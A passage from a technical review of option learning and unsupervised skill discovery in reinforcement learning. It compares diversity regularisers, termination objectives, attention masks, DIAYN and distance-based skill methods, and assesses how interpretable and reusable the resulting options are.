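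*Towards Unified Expressive Policy Optimization for Robust Robot Learning* (2025), an opinion paper, raises the related concern that penalties on single actions can produce policies that are "statically distinct but dynamically similar". For example, two options might take different actions at the start, one going up and then right and the other right and then up, but reach the same corner of an empty room. The paper proposes comparing whole action sequences by their velocities and accelerations. When all the options seem to behave alike, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking their action probabilities, the states they visit, and how well a classifier can distinguish them.

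### What else might hold an option together

Real agents may not learn such patchworks, because other parts of training can work against them. One is the deliberation cost, a penalty for switching options that Harb and colleagues introduced and Hyun and colleagues kept. An agent walking the corridor from right to left can follow the original X all the way. After the swap, it has to change options four times, for a total penalty of 0.04 before discounting, at 0.01 per switch.

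But this only discourages patchworks with many small pieces. In the four-rooms grid, the agent may have to choose a new option in every hallway anyway. Swapping two options throughout one room then adds no switches, so an option can lead to the north exit in one room and the south exit in the next without increasing the penalty. Unused options are never penalised.

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed cost with one that depends on the state. Their target for the cost is the value of the running option minus that of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. The return is always highest when the cost is zero, so they can't learn the cost from the return and instead fit it to the target separately. In Pinball, agents with the new cost succeeded in 52 percent of the first ten episodes after the goal moved, compared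 with 18 percent for agents with a fixed cost. The new cost should deter patchworks less than a fixed cost does, because another option becomes better at the edge of each patch, which makes the target cost zero where the agent needs to switch.

Compression offers a more direct remedy. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, learned skills from recorded behaviour and faced a similar ambiguity. A single skill for each whole recording reproduces the data perfectly, and so does a new skill at every step. They therefore looked for skills that reproduce the recordings while keeping this quantity small:

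(average number of skill choices per recording) × (entropy of those choices).

Suppose the recordings from the corridor contain as many walks to the left as to the right. With the original X and Y, each walk takes one choice with an entropy of 1 bit, while with the patchwork it takes five choices, for a total of 5 bits. Unlike the Hellinger distance, this measure gives the readable pair a better score. It still gives the same score to two sets of skills that need the same number of switches, so it would not detect the swapped room.

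The network itself may also discourage arbitrary options. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that training favours simple functions even when the objective doesn't reward simplicity. Similar game frames will usually produce similar outputs, so an option that reverses its behaviour between them is harder to represent. This probably rules out patchworks as arbitrary as the one in the corridor, but a function that is simple for a network can still be unintelligible to a person.

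### Giving the labels a meaning

Swapping labels has an effect once each label is tied to something outside the option. *PROMO* (2026) trains a four-legged robot with a single policy whose input includes a set of preferences between objectives. It also pushes the action distributions for different preferences apart in the same state, much as Hyun and colleagues do with options. But swapping a preference for one objective with a preference for another changes the reward. With a weight of one millionth, the extra term raised the policy's controllability score from 0.803 to 0.879, averaged over three seeds, though no weight was best on every measure. Choosing between preferences is closer to the coach's control over tactics that Hyun and colleagues wanted, though the designers decided beforehand what the preferences meant.

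*Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (Arumugam, Fan and Liu, 2025) trains options on segments of the agent's own experience. A detector looks for abrupt changes, such as in the reward, and cuts the agent's path into segments at those points. The method then clusters the segments and trains each option to imitate one cluster before reinforcement learning continues. It also adds a pairwise KL term to keep the options different. As printed, the formula adds this term to a loss that training minimises, which would make the options more alike, so the code presumably uses the opposite sign.

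In the four-rooms environment, agents with eight options needed 32 percent fewer steps than the plain option-critic. Arumugam and colleagues claim that their options are also more specialised, but they report only steps and rewards, not the distance between options. They changed several things at once and report no run without the KL term, so its contribution is unknown. The plain agents also used a temperature of 0.001, which Liu and Jing later found leaves options stuck on wrong actions, so they may have been too easy to beat.

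### Penalties on how options are used

The Hellinger regulariser affects what options do but not when the agent runs them. Researchers have put penalties on both when training agents to learn options from an expert's behaviour. In *OptionGAN* (Henderson, Chang and colleagues, 2017), an agent learns from the states an expert passed through, without seeing the expert's actions or rewards. Each option has its own learned reward function, which scores how much a state looks like the expert's, and the agent picks an option at every step.

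Two of their penalties act on the policy over options. A sparsity penalty measures how far each option's average probability of being chosen is from a target. A variance term rewards the agent when an option's probability of being chosen varies from state to state. An option that the agent picks with probability 0.5 everywhere has a variance of 0. If the agent always picks it in half of the states and never in the other half, the variance is 0.25, the maximum. Together these terms discourage options that are rarely chosen and options that are chosen about equally often in every state, neither of which the Hellinger regulariser penalises. But neither term depends on which states an option is chosen in, so an option that runs in every other cell of a corridor scores as well as one that runs in the left half.

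Henderson and colleagues also define a penalty on the mutual information between the outputs of two options' reward functions, which they estimate as −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the outputs. Unlike the Hellinger regulariser, this penalty favours options that are unrelated over options that are opposed. Two reward functions that always give opposite scores have a correlation of −1 and receive the largest possible penalty, because each score determines the other.

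Giammarino and Paschalidis (2021), in *Online Baum-Welch algorithm for Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, reused the sparsity and variance terms and added a KL term between the action distributions of each pair of options. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which option the expert was following at each step and refitting the options to match. They maximise the KL, the same unbounded quantity that Hyun and colleagues thought would ruin training. It probably does less harm here because the options must also fit the expert's actions, and the fit gets much worse if an option gives almost no probability to an action the expert took while apparently following it. The weight on the KL term is also small, at 0.01, compared with 1 for sparsity and 0.1 for variance.

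Giammarino and Paschalidis say they added these penalties to obtain "interpretable and transferable options". Their experiments compare only the reward of two versions of the algorithm, on four small tasks with two options each. They did not test whether the options were interpretable or transferable, and they did not train without the penalties.

Henderson and colleagues varied the strength of one of their regularisers, the sparsity penalty, in agents with four options. With a strong penalty, the agents used all four about equally, at 27, 21, 25 and 25 percent. With a weak one, two options went unused and the others were used 62 and 38 percent of the time. The weaker penalty gave better performance, most clearly in HalfCheetah, where the agent quickly dropped one option and divided its time among the other three. The researchers conclude that forcing equal use can do harm, and suggest that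 HalfCheetah has enough separate parts for three options rather than the four the agent's designers chose.

Henderson and colleagues' Hopper agent is an example of a coarse patchwork. They could describe when each of its two options was active. One ran while the foot rolled on landing and while it folded in for the flight. The other ran during the last part of take-off and while the body was still in flight. The options stayed active for stretches of time, although the agent could switch at every step. Each of the four phases is easy to recognise, but each option covers two of them, so an observer can't tell from the option's label alone which phase comes next.

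Options helped most when the demonstrations came from different environments. The experts had learned under 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times the Earth's gravity, and the new agent had to move under normal gravity. In HalfCheetah, an agent with a single policy scored 1,296, one with two options scored 1,679 and one with four scored 2,219. The policy over options also partly sorted the demonstrations by gravity. It assigned most states from 0.75 to one option and most from 1.25 to another, but spread those from 0.5 and 1.5 over several options. Henderson and colleagues could recognise this division because they knew which gravity each demonstration came from.

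## Diversity in rewards, terminations and attention: three extensions of the option-critic

The Hellinger regulariser acts on the options' action probabilities and leaves the rest of the option-critic unchanged. Other extensions from 2019 to 2022 change the reward the agent collects, the rule that stops an option, or the input each option receives, so their options differ in what they do, where they end or what they can see. An observer learns more from differences in endings and inputs than from differences in actions.

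### A bonus for states where options disagree

Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, pay the agent for differences between its options. The reward at each step becomes

(1 − τ) · task reward + τ · bonus(s),

where τ sets how much the bonus counts. The bonus is the cross-entropy between two options' action distributions in the current state, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. Their full formula also rewards randomness in each option and in the choice of option, but they left those terms out because their agents already receive an entropy bonus.

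Cross-entropy is the entropy of the first distribution plus the KL divergence between the two, so it has no upper limit, and it also grows when options become more random. For example, with four actions, two identical options might choose one action with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Their bonus is 0.94. If both become uniformly random, the bonus rises to 1.39, although the options are still identical. If they instead favour different actions, each with probability 0.7, the bonus is 2.11.

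The agent receives the same bonus in a state whichever action it takes there, so in the algorithm as printed, the bonus can't directly change which action an option prefers in that state. It makes an action more attractive only when that action leads to later states where the options differ. The bonus therefore mostly steers the agent towards states where the options already disagree, whereas Hyun and colleagues' regulariser pushes the probabilities apart directly.

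Kamat and Precup tested the bonus on MuJoCo robots with two options and 20 random seeds. Agents with the bonus learned faster and scored higher than the plain option-critic. One option could still come to dominate, however, and in Walker2d both kinds of agent lost performance late in training as this happened.

The weight τ needed tuning for each task. It was 0.2 in Ant, Hopper and Walker2d but 0.7 in HalfCheetah, where the task reward therefore had a weight of only 0.3. In the four-rooms grid and in several mazes where rewards are rare, Kamat and Precup switched the bonus off, because an agent might otherwise diversify its options instead of learning the task.

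### Stopping where options differ most

To keep both options in use, Kamat and Precup also replaced the termination gradient, which stops an option when another looks better. Their new rule maximises the average of

β(s,o) · D(s), where D(s) = (bonus(s) − mean) / standard deviation,

with the mean and standard deviation taken over recently visited states. The probability of stopping rises where the options differ more than usual and falls elsewhere. The idea is that a choice between options matters most where they would act differently, as in a hallway, and that stopping there gives every option a chance to run and improve.

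Suppose the bonus is 1.0 in four states and 2.0 in a fifth. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the standardized bonus D(s) is −0.5 in the four states and +2 in the fifth, where options will learn to stop. If the fifth value were 1.001, D(s) would be the same. A cluster of terminations therefore marks where options differ most, but the difference may be tiny. D(s) also doesn't depend on which option is running, so the rule pushes all options to stop in the same places.

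In four rooms, with four options and the bonus turned off, agents with the new rule learned about as quickly as option-critic agents. When Kamat and Precup then moved the goal, as Bacon and colleagues had done, the agents with the new rule recovered faster, by almost 70 steps on average over 300 runs. Terminations clustered around the hallways in both kinds of agent, so this pattern alone can't explain the gap. Both kinds used the temperature of 0.001 that Liu and Jing later blamed for options stuck on wrong actions, so the new rule may simply have helped agents leave a stuck option.

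The new agents' clearest success is in option usage. On the MuJoCo tasks, they kept both options in use, while the option-critic kept only one. They also scored higher than both the option-critic and PPO, a standard flat method. They learned more slowly at first, which Kamat and Precup attribute to training two options instead of one. With three or four options, they needed still more experience.

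Three further tasks changed partway through training, again with two options and 20 runs each:

- **HalfCheetah with a hurdle.** The hurdle became 0.8 metres higher after two million steps. The new agents learned faster and adapted faster than both rivals, and PPO recovered better than the option-critic.
- **Hopper with an icy block.** A frictionless block moved by half a metre after one million steps. The new agents and the option-critic had improved at a similar rate until then, but afterwards the new agents were steadier and kept improving.
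- **T-maze.** The goal that the agent visited most disappeared after 200,000 steps, leaving the one at the other end. The option-critic recovered better at first, but the new agents finished higher.

These results show that the agent as a whole adapts well. Kamat and Precup count them as evidence of reusable options, but the agents kept training after each change, and nobody measured whether either option still did what it had done before.

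### What a chosen trajectory can show

Kamat and Precup also call their options interpretable, based on sample runs from three tasks. In the T-maze, the agent switches options in the stem, before turning left or right, and then follows a single option to the goal. In OneRoom, where the agent has to find a red box, one option turns it on the spot until the box comes into view and the other moves it towards the box. In Hopper, options stop while the robot is in the air, just before it descends, and according to the caption both options "collaborate" to keep it balanced.

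OneRoom is the best of the three examples because its description lets us predict that the agent will turn whenever the first option runs. The T-maze run is harder to interpret. Kamat and Precup take it as a sign that each option can specialise in one goal, but a run that ends at one goal can't show what the other option would have done. The Hopper caption describes only where the options switch, not what either of them does.

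A picture of one run is good evidence that training can produce such a division of labour, but not of how often it does. Even if only one trained agent in ten divided the task in a readable way, there would be an 88 percent chance of finding at least one among 20 seeds. Kamat and Precup published videos of all their experiments, which most researchers don't do, but they didn't count how many of the 20 agents had a scanning option.

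Selection also happens inside a single run. The policy over options may start the first option only when the box is out of view, when turning is the right thing to do. Starting the option with the box already in view would test whether the option itself makes the agent turn. One could also show people five runs and ask them to predict the sixth. Both tests work on trained agents, so they would have taken little extra work.

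### Options with predictable endings

The hallway options that Sutton and colleagues wrote by hand are easy to understand largely because each ends in a known place. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, train options to have this property. For each option o they minimise

H(X_f | o),

the entropy of the state X_f where the option ends, taken over all the states where it starts. An option that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that ends equally often in four corners has 2 bits.

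Counting all starts together is essential because it lets the objective penalize options that last a single step, a common form of collapse. An option that always stops one cell to the right of where it began has a perfectly predictable end for any given start, but over a whole room it ends in many different cells and so scores poorly.

Only the termination function learns from this objective. The intra-option policies still learn from task reward, so no weight has to balance the two aims. To train the termination function, the agent also learns a model of where each option tends to end. When an option has passed through state x and stopped in x_f, the main term of the update is

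log P(x) − log P(x_f),

where P is the share of the option's runs that end in each state. If the option ends in a doorway 60 percent of the time and in a corner 5 percent of the time, and on this occasion it went through the doorway and stopped in the corner, the term is log 12, or about 2.5. The probability of stopping in the doorway goes up. A second term corrects for the starting state.

An option that always ends in the same state minimises the entropy, whichever state that is. In a test on a very small problem, the algorithm settled on the state the agent visited most. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to work, because an option that never stops has no end state. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not see this happen, but they leave a general safeguard as an open problem.

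They compared their agents with the option-critic plus a deliberation cost in a four-rooms maze, which the agents saw as a top-down image. The goal moved among eight places every 20 episodes. The policy over options received the goal's location but the options did not, so no single option could solve every task. Even so, with the deliberation cost, termination probabilities tended to settle at 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere. With the new objective, most options terminated almost only in one small region, although some had more than one such region. Agents with the new objective also learned faster throughout.

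A further experiment tested whether predictable endings are useful for planning. Harutyunyan and colleagues hand-wrote sets of four options that differed in their targets and in how precisely they stopped, added the primitive moves, and ran ten sweeps of value iteration for every possible goal. More predictable sets generally gave better plans. Options learned with the new objective did about as well as the more precise hand-written options with random targets, while those learned with a deliberation cost were barely better than primitive moves alone.

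### Endings that give the option away

Predictable endings don't make options different. Four copies of one option, all ending in the same doorway, have an entropy of 0 each. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2020), in *Diverse Exploration via InfoMax Options*, deal with this by maximising a mutual information,

I(X_f ; O | X_s) = H(O | X_s) − H(O | X_s, X_f),

where X_s is the state in which the option starts. It is high when someone who knows where an option started and where it ended can tell which option it was. Their method is called the InfoMax Option Critic. It trains a classifier p(o | x_s, x_f) to make this guess and then uses it to adjust the termination function. For a state x on the way, the update is proportional to

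log p(o | x_s, x) − log p(o | x_s, x_f).

An option becomes more likely to stop at x if stopping there would have made the option easier to identify. Telling four options apart is much easier than estimating a probability for every possible end state, which the Termination Critic requires.

Each objective misses something that the other captures. The table gives the scores, in bits, for three sets of options in a four-rooms grid with 104 cells. Every start is equally likely, the agent picks each of four options equally often, and moves always succeed. The last column is the mutual information without knowledge of the start.

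| Four options | H(X_f given o), lower is better | I(X_f;O given X_s), higher is better | I(X_f;O), higher is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All go to the same hallway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step up, down, left or right | over 6 | about 1.9 | under 0.5 |
| Each goes to its own hallway | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The Termination Critic's objective can't distinguish copies from proper hallway options, and the InfoMax objective barely distinguishes single steps from hallway options. Only the quantity in the last column gives a clearly better score to the set a person would choose. Harutyunyan and colleagues suggest using this quantity to add diversity. Kanagawa and Kaneko note that it would keep each option's end region small, but they chose the version that depends on the start because it is easier to optimise. Neither group trained on the quantity in the last column.

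Dependence on the start also brings back the label-swapping problem, because two options can swap exits from one room to the next. The start and end together still identify each option, so the score stays at its maximum, but an observer would need a separate description of each option for each room.

Kanagawa and Kaneko tested exploration in a four-rooms grid with two nearby goals worth 1 point and a distant one worth 2. Their agents found the distant goal in most of ten trials, the option-critic found it occasionally, and a flat agent never did. Because they had also changed how agents choose options and estimate advantages, they gave an option-critic the same improvements but kept its old termination rule. This control did worse than the full method, so the new objective helped. In a billiards task with moving goals, there was no visible difference between the two. Performance was similar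 with two, four and six options and much worse with eight.

The InfoMax agent's options learned to end in clearly distinct regions. One stopped mainly in the right-hand rooms and another in the left-hand rooms, whereas the option-critic's end regions overlapped and one of its options had none. But all four of the InfoMax agent's options headed for the same distant goal, with some variation in route, so they were more like stages of one task than four different skills. Kanagawa and Kaneko say they picked the best model from several trials for these pictures.

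### Options that see different things

*Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022) changes what each option observes. Each option has a mask, which contains a number between 0 and 1 for each part of the observation. The agent multiplies the observation by the mask, and the option's value, policy and termination function depend only on the result.

In four rooms, the observation is a list with one entry per cell, 1 for the agent's cell and 0 for the rest. The mask therefore has one weight per cell and can be read as a map of the building. In cells where the weight is near 0, the option receives almost nothing but zeros and can't tell one cell from another, so the option is of little use there. Chunduru and Precup point out that the masks in effect bring back the initiation sets that the option-critic left out.

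The masks learn from the task reward plus extra terms, which depend on the environment:

- **Four rooms, diversity:** a penalty on the cosine similarity between each pair of masks, with a weight of 4.0. The similarity is 0 when no cell has weight in both masks.
- **Four rooms, smoothness:** a penalty on changes in an option's mask between consecutive states on the agent's path, with a weight of 2.0. It discourages small patches and frequent switching, much as a deliberation cost does.
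- **Atari, diversity:** a reward for the sum of absolute differences between masks, with a weight of 500.
- **Atari, sparsity:** a penalty on the sum of the mask values, with a weight of 0.02, so that each option relies on few features.

In an example run in four rooms, the plain option-critic used one option 88 percent of the time, another 12 percent and two not at all, or 1.4 effective options. With masks, the shares were 20, 34, 8 and 38 percent, or 3.5 effective options. Over ten runs, one option's mask clearly dominated in 68 percent of cells, and in the rest, two masks usually competed.

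It is less certain how well the masks predict usage. Chunduru and Precup report that an option runs with probability 0.17 in states where its mask is below 0.01, which they consider low. But if the agent ignored the masks and picked among four options at random, the figure would be 0.25. Someone who assumed that an option never runs where its mask is near zero would often be wrong.

The transfer tests are more informative than most because they freeze the main body of the network. After 30,000 episodes, either the goal moved or a hallway closed, and only the masks and the output layers could still learn. The agents with masks recovered faster than the option-critic, which in several runs never adapted to a closed hallway. In the pictured example, the masks stayed almost the same and each option still covered its own area. Chunduru and Precup suggest that their agent may only have needed to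 reverse one option. That would be modularity in the strict sense, but they didn't test it by retraining one option while holding the other three fixed.

They also tried hand-written masks that limit each option to one room, which is probably the division a person would find easiest to read. Agents with these masks learned more slowly than both agents with learned masks and the plain option-critic. Two options per room helped, but not enough to catch up. The likely reason is that an agent with one option per room has no alternative while that option is still bad. When the number of learned options was raised to eight, some of the ten runs did not converge, and the published learning curve leaves them out.

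In Atari games, the masks apply to features inside the network, and each of the two options relied on about 20 percent of them. In Seaquest, one option ran about 70 percent of the time and seemed to focus on fish and divers near the middle of the screen. The other seemed to focus on the oxygen bar and on objects arriving at the edges. Chunduru and Precup are rightly cautious about these descriptions, because a person can't look at internal features directly.

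Chunduru and Precup built a version of their method for Asterix with masks over the pixels. The masks show that one option attends to the upper half of the screen and the other to the lower half. This version needed four weights instead of two and considerable tuning, and it scored about the same as the option-critic. They also warn that it forces the options to divide up every frame, even when one of them needs all of it. A mask shows which information an option receives but not how the option acts on it, so two options with the same view could still move in opposite directions.

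### What each difference tells an observer

Suppose an observer knows only that option 2 has just started. In Kamat and Precup's agents, the observer can infer that the next actions may differ from option 1's, but not how, and both options are likely to stop in the same places. With the Termination Critic, the observer can predict where the agent is going from where option 2 usually ends. The InfoMax agents allow the same prediction if the observer has a separate list of endings for each starting point. With masks over cells, the observer knows roughly which region the agent will cross, but not where it is heading.

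End states are the most useful of these because they support a falsifiable prediction. A concentrated termination function shows where an option finishes, and a mask complements it by showing where the option applies. None of the four papers combines the two or has people make predictions.

### Replications and later work

Kanagawa and Kaneko left the Termination Critic out of their comparisons because their implementation did not reliably reproduce its published results. This is a reason for caution about the most readable of these methods, although their code could also be at fault. No independent replication of the other three methods seems to have appeared by 2026.

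Later researchers have mostly cited these four methods without testing them. The background section of *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes the attention masks as a form of initiation set. *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs* (2025) compares a new method with six earlier option methods on ten MuJoCo tasks, but not with any of these four. The same paper also cites several studies in which agents with options had no significant advantage over flat agents on single tasks. Kamat and Precup's agent, which outperformed PPO, is an exception, but that result still needs checking.

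In their 2026 study of the option-critic, Liu and Jing prove that a termination rule trained on return either does nothing or can block exploration. They call both the deliberation cost and the Termination Critic stopgaps. The label suits the deliberation cost better, because the Termination Critic doesn't train termination on return. Liu and Jing leave open whether predictable terminations could help.

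With eight options, Liu and Jing's policy over options picked an option that was stuck on a wrong action in 43 percent of states, even though another option would have worked there. Attention masks that show where each option is competent are meant to prevent this mistake, but Liu and Jing did not try them.

For future diversity terms, they propose measuring how many independently failing options would all fail together as often as the set does. If each option fails in a share p of states and all of them fail together in a share q, this number is κ = log q / log p. In their eight-option agents, each option failed in 59 percent of states and all eight failed together in 3.9 percent, so κ was 6.2. This is a useful measure of how well the options compensate for each other's failures, but not of whether anyone can understand them, since options that fail at random in most of the building can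 score close to the maximum.

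## DIAYN: skills told apart by the states they reach

Kanagawa and Kaneko used mutual information only to decide where options stop, and still learned the actions inside each option from the task reward. Unsupervised skill discovery uses no task reward. The agent receives a code and earns reward when a classifier can recover that code from the states the agent reaches.

### Guessing an option from where it ended

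*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) trains options to be told apart by their final states. At the start of an episode, the agent draws an option from a distribution p and follows it to a final state. A classifier q then guesses the option from that state. The reward is log q − log p, where p is the probability of drawing the option that ran and q is the probability the classifier gives it. If one option always leads to state 1 and two others always lead to state 2, Gregor and colleagues count two options instead of three, because state 2 doesn't reveal which of the two ran.

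They tested the method with 30 options in a small grid where, after each step, the agent was pushed in a random direction with probability 0.2. Each option learned to go to its own small area, so an observer can see where every option leads from a map of these areas.

The method was hard to scale up. When neural networks replaced simple linear functions, training failed unless the researchers froze either the reward or the policy while the other learned. The method also discouraged exploration. When the agent reaches a new place, the classifier has no examples of options ending there and will probably misidentify the option. The agent then gets a low reward and learns to stay away.

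A second algorithm worked better, reaching the equivalent of about 400 different end states in a four-rooms grid of 25 by 25 cells. But it predicts single actions, so it has no list of options that anyone could name.

### From mutual information to a reward

Eysenbach and colleagues call their method DIAYN, after the title of their paper. DIAYN guesses the skill from every state instead of only the last one, draws all skills equally often, and rewards random actions. With A for the action, it maximises

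I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S).

The first term makes skills easy to guess from states, and the second makes the skills, taken together, act randomly. The third penalises skills that an observer could recognise from their actions in a given state, the opposite of Hyun and colleagues' Hellinger regulariser. Eysenbach and colleagues reason that an observer can't see how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup doesn't move, so DIAYN rewards a difference in actions only if it changes which states the agent visits.

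Writing out both mutual informations makes H(A|S) cancel:

H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

The first two terms are the average of log p(z|s) − log p(z). The agent can't compute p(z|s) exactly, because that would require knowing how often every skill visits every state. It therefore trains a classifier q(z|s), called the discriminator, to estimate it. On average, log q(z|s) falls short of log p(z|s) by a KL divergence, which is never negative, so using q gives a lower bound on the objective. The reward at each step is

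r = log q(z|s) − log p(z).

The discriminator learns to guess the skill, and the skills learn to make its guesses correct.

The remaining term, H(A|S,Z), rewards each skill for acting randomly, with a weight of 0.1. A skill that acts randomly wanders, so it has to stay far from the other skills to remain recognisable. The term therefore also favours dividing the space along short borders. If two skills split a grid like the black and white squares of a chessboard, the discriminator could guess perfectly, but neither skill could take a step without entering the other's squares. The shortest borders are at narrow places such as doorways, so in four rooms the term points towards one skill per room, which a person might also choose. The Hellinger distance does not favour short borders.

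DIAYN keeps training every skill because the distribution p(z) is fixed. Gregor and colleagues' method can learn p, and Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in DIAYN. The best p(z) is then proportional to exp(average log q(z|s)). If the average is −0.1 for one skill and −2.3 for another, the first is sampled nine times as often. With 50 skills, learning p cut the effective number of skills by a factor of about ten. Fixing p prevents this form of collapse during training, but a policy over options that later learns a task can still ignore most of the skills.

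With p fixed, −log p(z) is a constant, but it matters in tasks where an episode can end early. Without this term, the reward is never positive, so a robot maximizes its return by falling over immediately to end the episode. Adding the term keeps the reward at or above zero whenever the discriminator does at least as well as chance.

### The ceiling at log 4

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25, and the reward depends only on the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill:

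| q(z given s) | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.97 | 1.36 |
| 1.00 | 1.39 |

Since a probability can't exceed 1, the reward can't exceed log 4, or about 1.39. If a robot's four skills hold its knee at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, a network that reads the exact joint angle can tell them apart perfectly. Each skill then earns about 1.39 per step while it holds its angle, which is the most that running, hopping, flipping and crawling could earn as a set of four skills.

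Moving skills might even earn less, because they often pass through similar poses. If the discriminator is at chance for the first 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode and perfect afterwards, the total reward before discounting is 1,317 instead of 1,386. The entropy term helps somewhat, since random movement would blur knee angles a tenth of a degree apart. Skills therefore have to differ by more than that, but the differences still need not be useful.

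Using 50 skills raises the ceiling to 3.9. The discriminator then has to make more distinctions, but they can be just as trivial.

### What DIAYN's skills did

In practice, many of the skills were much better than this minimum. Eysenbach and colleagues trained three simulated robots without a task reward. HalfCheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. Hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged Ant learned to jump and to walk along many different curves, though never in a straight line.

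The researchers chose these names after watching the skills. The names fit the pictured examples, but nobody counted how many skills lacked an obvious name or asked people to predict what a skill would do from a new starting position. The task rewards give a rough idea of what the other skills did. Some Hopper skills hopped or stood for the whole episode, while others fell over immediately.

The researchers tested whether the discriminator could predict how well a skill would match a demonstration. They gave it the states from a demonstration and picked the skill it rated most likely to have produced them. HalfCheetah could imitate standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but not a handstand. Across 600 imitation tasks, the more confident the discriminator was, the more closely the chosen skill followed the demonstration. A user could therefore tell from low confidence, before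 running any skill, that none of them fits. However, the demonstrations in the 600 tasks came from another run of DIAYN, so they were probably easier to match than a person's would be.

Skills also helped with new tasks. A high-level policy chose a skill every 10 steps to get HalfCheetah over hurdles, and every 100 steps to take Ant to five waypoints in order. In both tasks, it beat flat agents, including one with an exploration bonus. It did better still on the Ant task when the discriminator received only the position of the robot's centre of mass during training, so that skills could be told apart only by where the robot went, not by its pose. This required a person to decide which differences between skills should count.

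### When the difference is only a pose

Without such help, DIAYN often learns skills that differ only in minor ways, as in the knee-angle example. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared methods in a simulation where a robot arm can push an object across a table. DIAYN's skills moved the gripper to different positions but did not interact with the object.

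Park and colleagues trace this to a property of mutual information. For any invertible function f,

I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z).

Shrinking all distances between states a thousandfold leaves DIAYN's score unchanged, and the agent gains nothing by travelling further once its skills are distinguishable. The resulting skills have been called "static".

Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, found a similar result with a robot arm that started as far as possible from an object. They sampled 200 skills from each method, and none of the skills from DIAYN or another method based on mutual information moved the object.

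### Paying for distance

Distance-based methods replace the guessing game with a reward that has no fixed ceiling. They train a function φ that maps each state to a point in the space of codes, and treat the code z as a direction in that space. The reward for a step from s to s′ is

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ d(x,y).

The limit d prevents the network from scoring highly by assigning distant points to nearly identical states. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and leave (φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z. With z = (1, 0), a skill that moves 3 units along the first axis earns 3 and one that moves 6 units earns 6, whereas under DIAYN both could earn the maximum.

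Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) showed in *METRA* that this reward approximately maximises a Wasserstein dependency measure between the code and the final state. Like mutual information, it measures how strongly the two depend on each other, but it keeps growing as the final states for different codes move further apart.

The skills the agent learns now depend on the distance d. An earlier method used Euclidean distance between states, which a robot arm can increase by waving about. Park and colleagues' method, CSD, instead uses −log p(s′|s), up to a constant, where p is the probability of a transition under the current skills. A transition with probability 0.5 counts as a distance of 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 as 4.6. Gripper movements soon become common while object movements remain rare, so the agent turns to moving the object. In Park and colleagues' experiment, CSD learned to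 push the object in different directions without anyone specifying that it mattered.

These methods make it easier to tell from a skill's code where the skill leads. Opposite codes lead in opposite directions, at least as measured by φ, and similar codes should give similar behaviour. An observer can also choose a skill for a goal state g by setting z to the direction from φ(s) to φ(g).

But people can't interpret a direction in φ until someone has watched what the agent does when it follows that direction, and a continuous code doesn't provide a short list of skills to describe. Rarity is also a poor guide to whether a behaviour is meaningful, since a robot can fall over in many unusual ways. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) reports that METRA's skills fail to produce meaningful behaviour in agents with many joints. It proposes building the space of codes from reference data before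 exploration starts, so that the agent explores within movements people have already selected.

### Options learned alongside the task

DIAYN learns its skills before a task is given, so its training can't favour the differences that the task will need. Zhang, Yu and Xu (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning by Discovering Intrinsic Options*, trained both levels of the hierarchy together. In their method, HIDIO, a scheduler learns from task reward and sends a continuous code to a worker every three steps. The worker never receives the task reward, but is rewarded when a discriminator can recover the code from the worker's recent states and actions, with a small bonus for randomness. The task still influences the options, because the scheduler determines which codes the worker trains on and in which states.

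Zhang and colleagues tested six kinds of input to the discriminator. The most successful were generally the current action with the option's starting state, the current action with the next state, and the change in state. The next state alone, which is closest to DIAYN, was not among them. This lends some support to Hyun and colleagues' focus on actions, at least for options this short.

The agents had to reach a position with a robot arm, push an object, drive to a goal and kick a ball into a goal, with almost no reward until they succeeded. Over three runs per task, HIDIO solved the reaching task and succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time at pushing, 60 to 80 percent at driving and 30 to 40 percent at kicking. The flat agents and two other hierarchical methods did worse on all four and largely failed at driving and kicking. Learning the options first and then freezing them worked about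 as well for pushing but worse for kicking.

To see what each option did without the scheduler, Zhang and colleagues held a code fixed for a whole episode. In the kicking task, one option drove straight ahead and knocked the ball into the goal. Three others turned right at different speeds and angles, one so sharply that the robot tipped over. The scheduler normally changes the code after three steps, so an observer who recognises a right turn can predict only the next few steps.

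HIDIO also does not show that options can be reused. Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of a code open and suggest learning new options for each new task. This is convenient for the designer, but a description of option 3 from the old task then no longer applies.

### Measuring difference in words

Rho and colleagues tried to bring the measure of difference closer to what people notice. Their method keeps the distance-based reward but defines d through language:

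1. Fixed rules turn the numbers that describe a state into a sentence.
2. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, uses a prompt written by the researchers to produce a description of that state.
3. A second model turns the description into a vector.
4. The distance between two states is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors.

If an arm bends its elbow and the description stays the same, the distance between the descriptions is 0 and the agent gets no reward. In the object-moving test, the prompt called for the distance between the arm and the object until the object moved, and then for how far it had moved. The skills moved the object 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as the next-best method's skills did.

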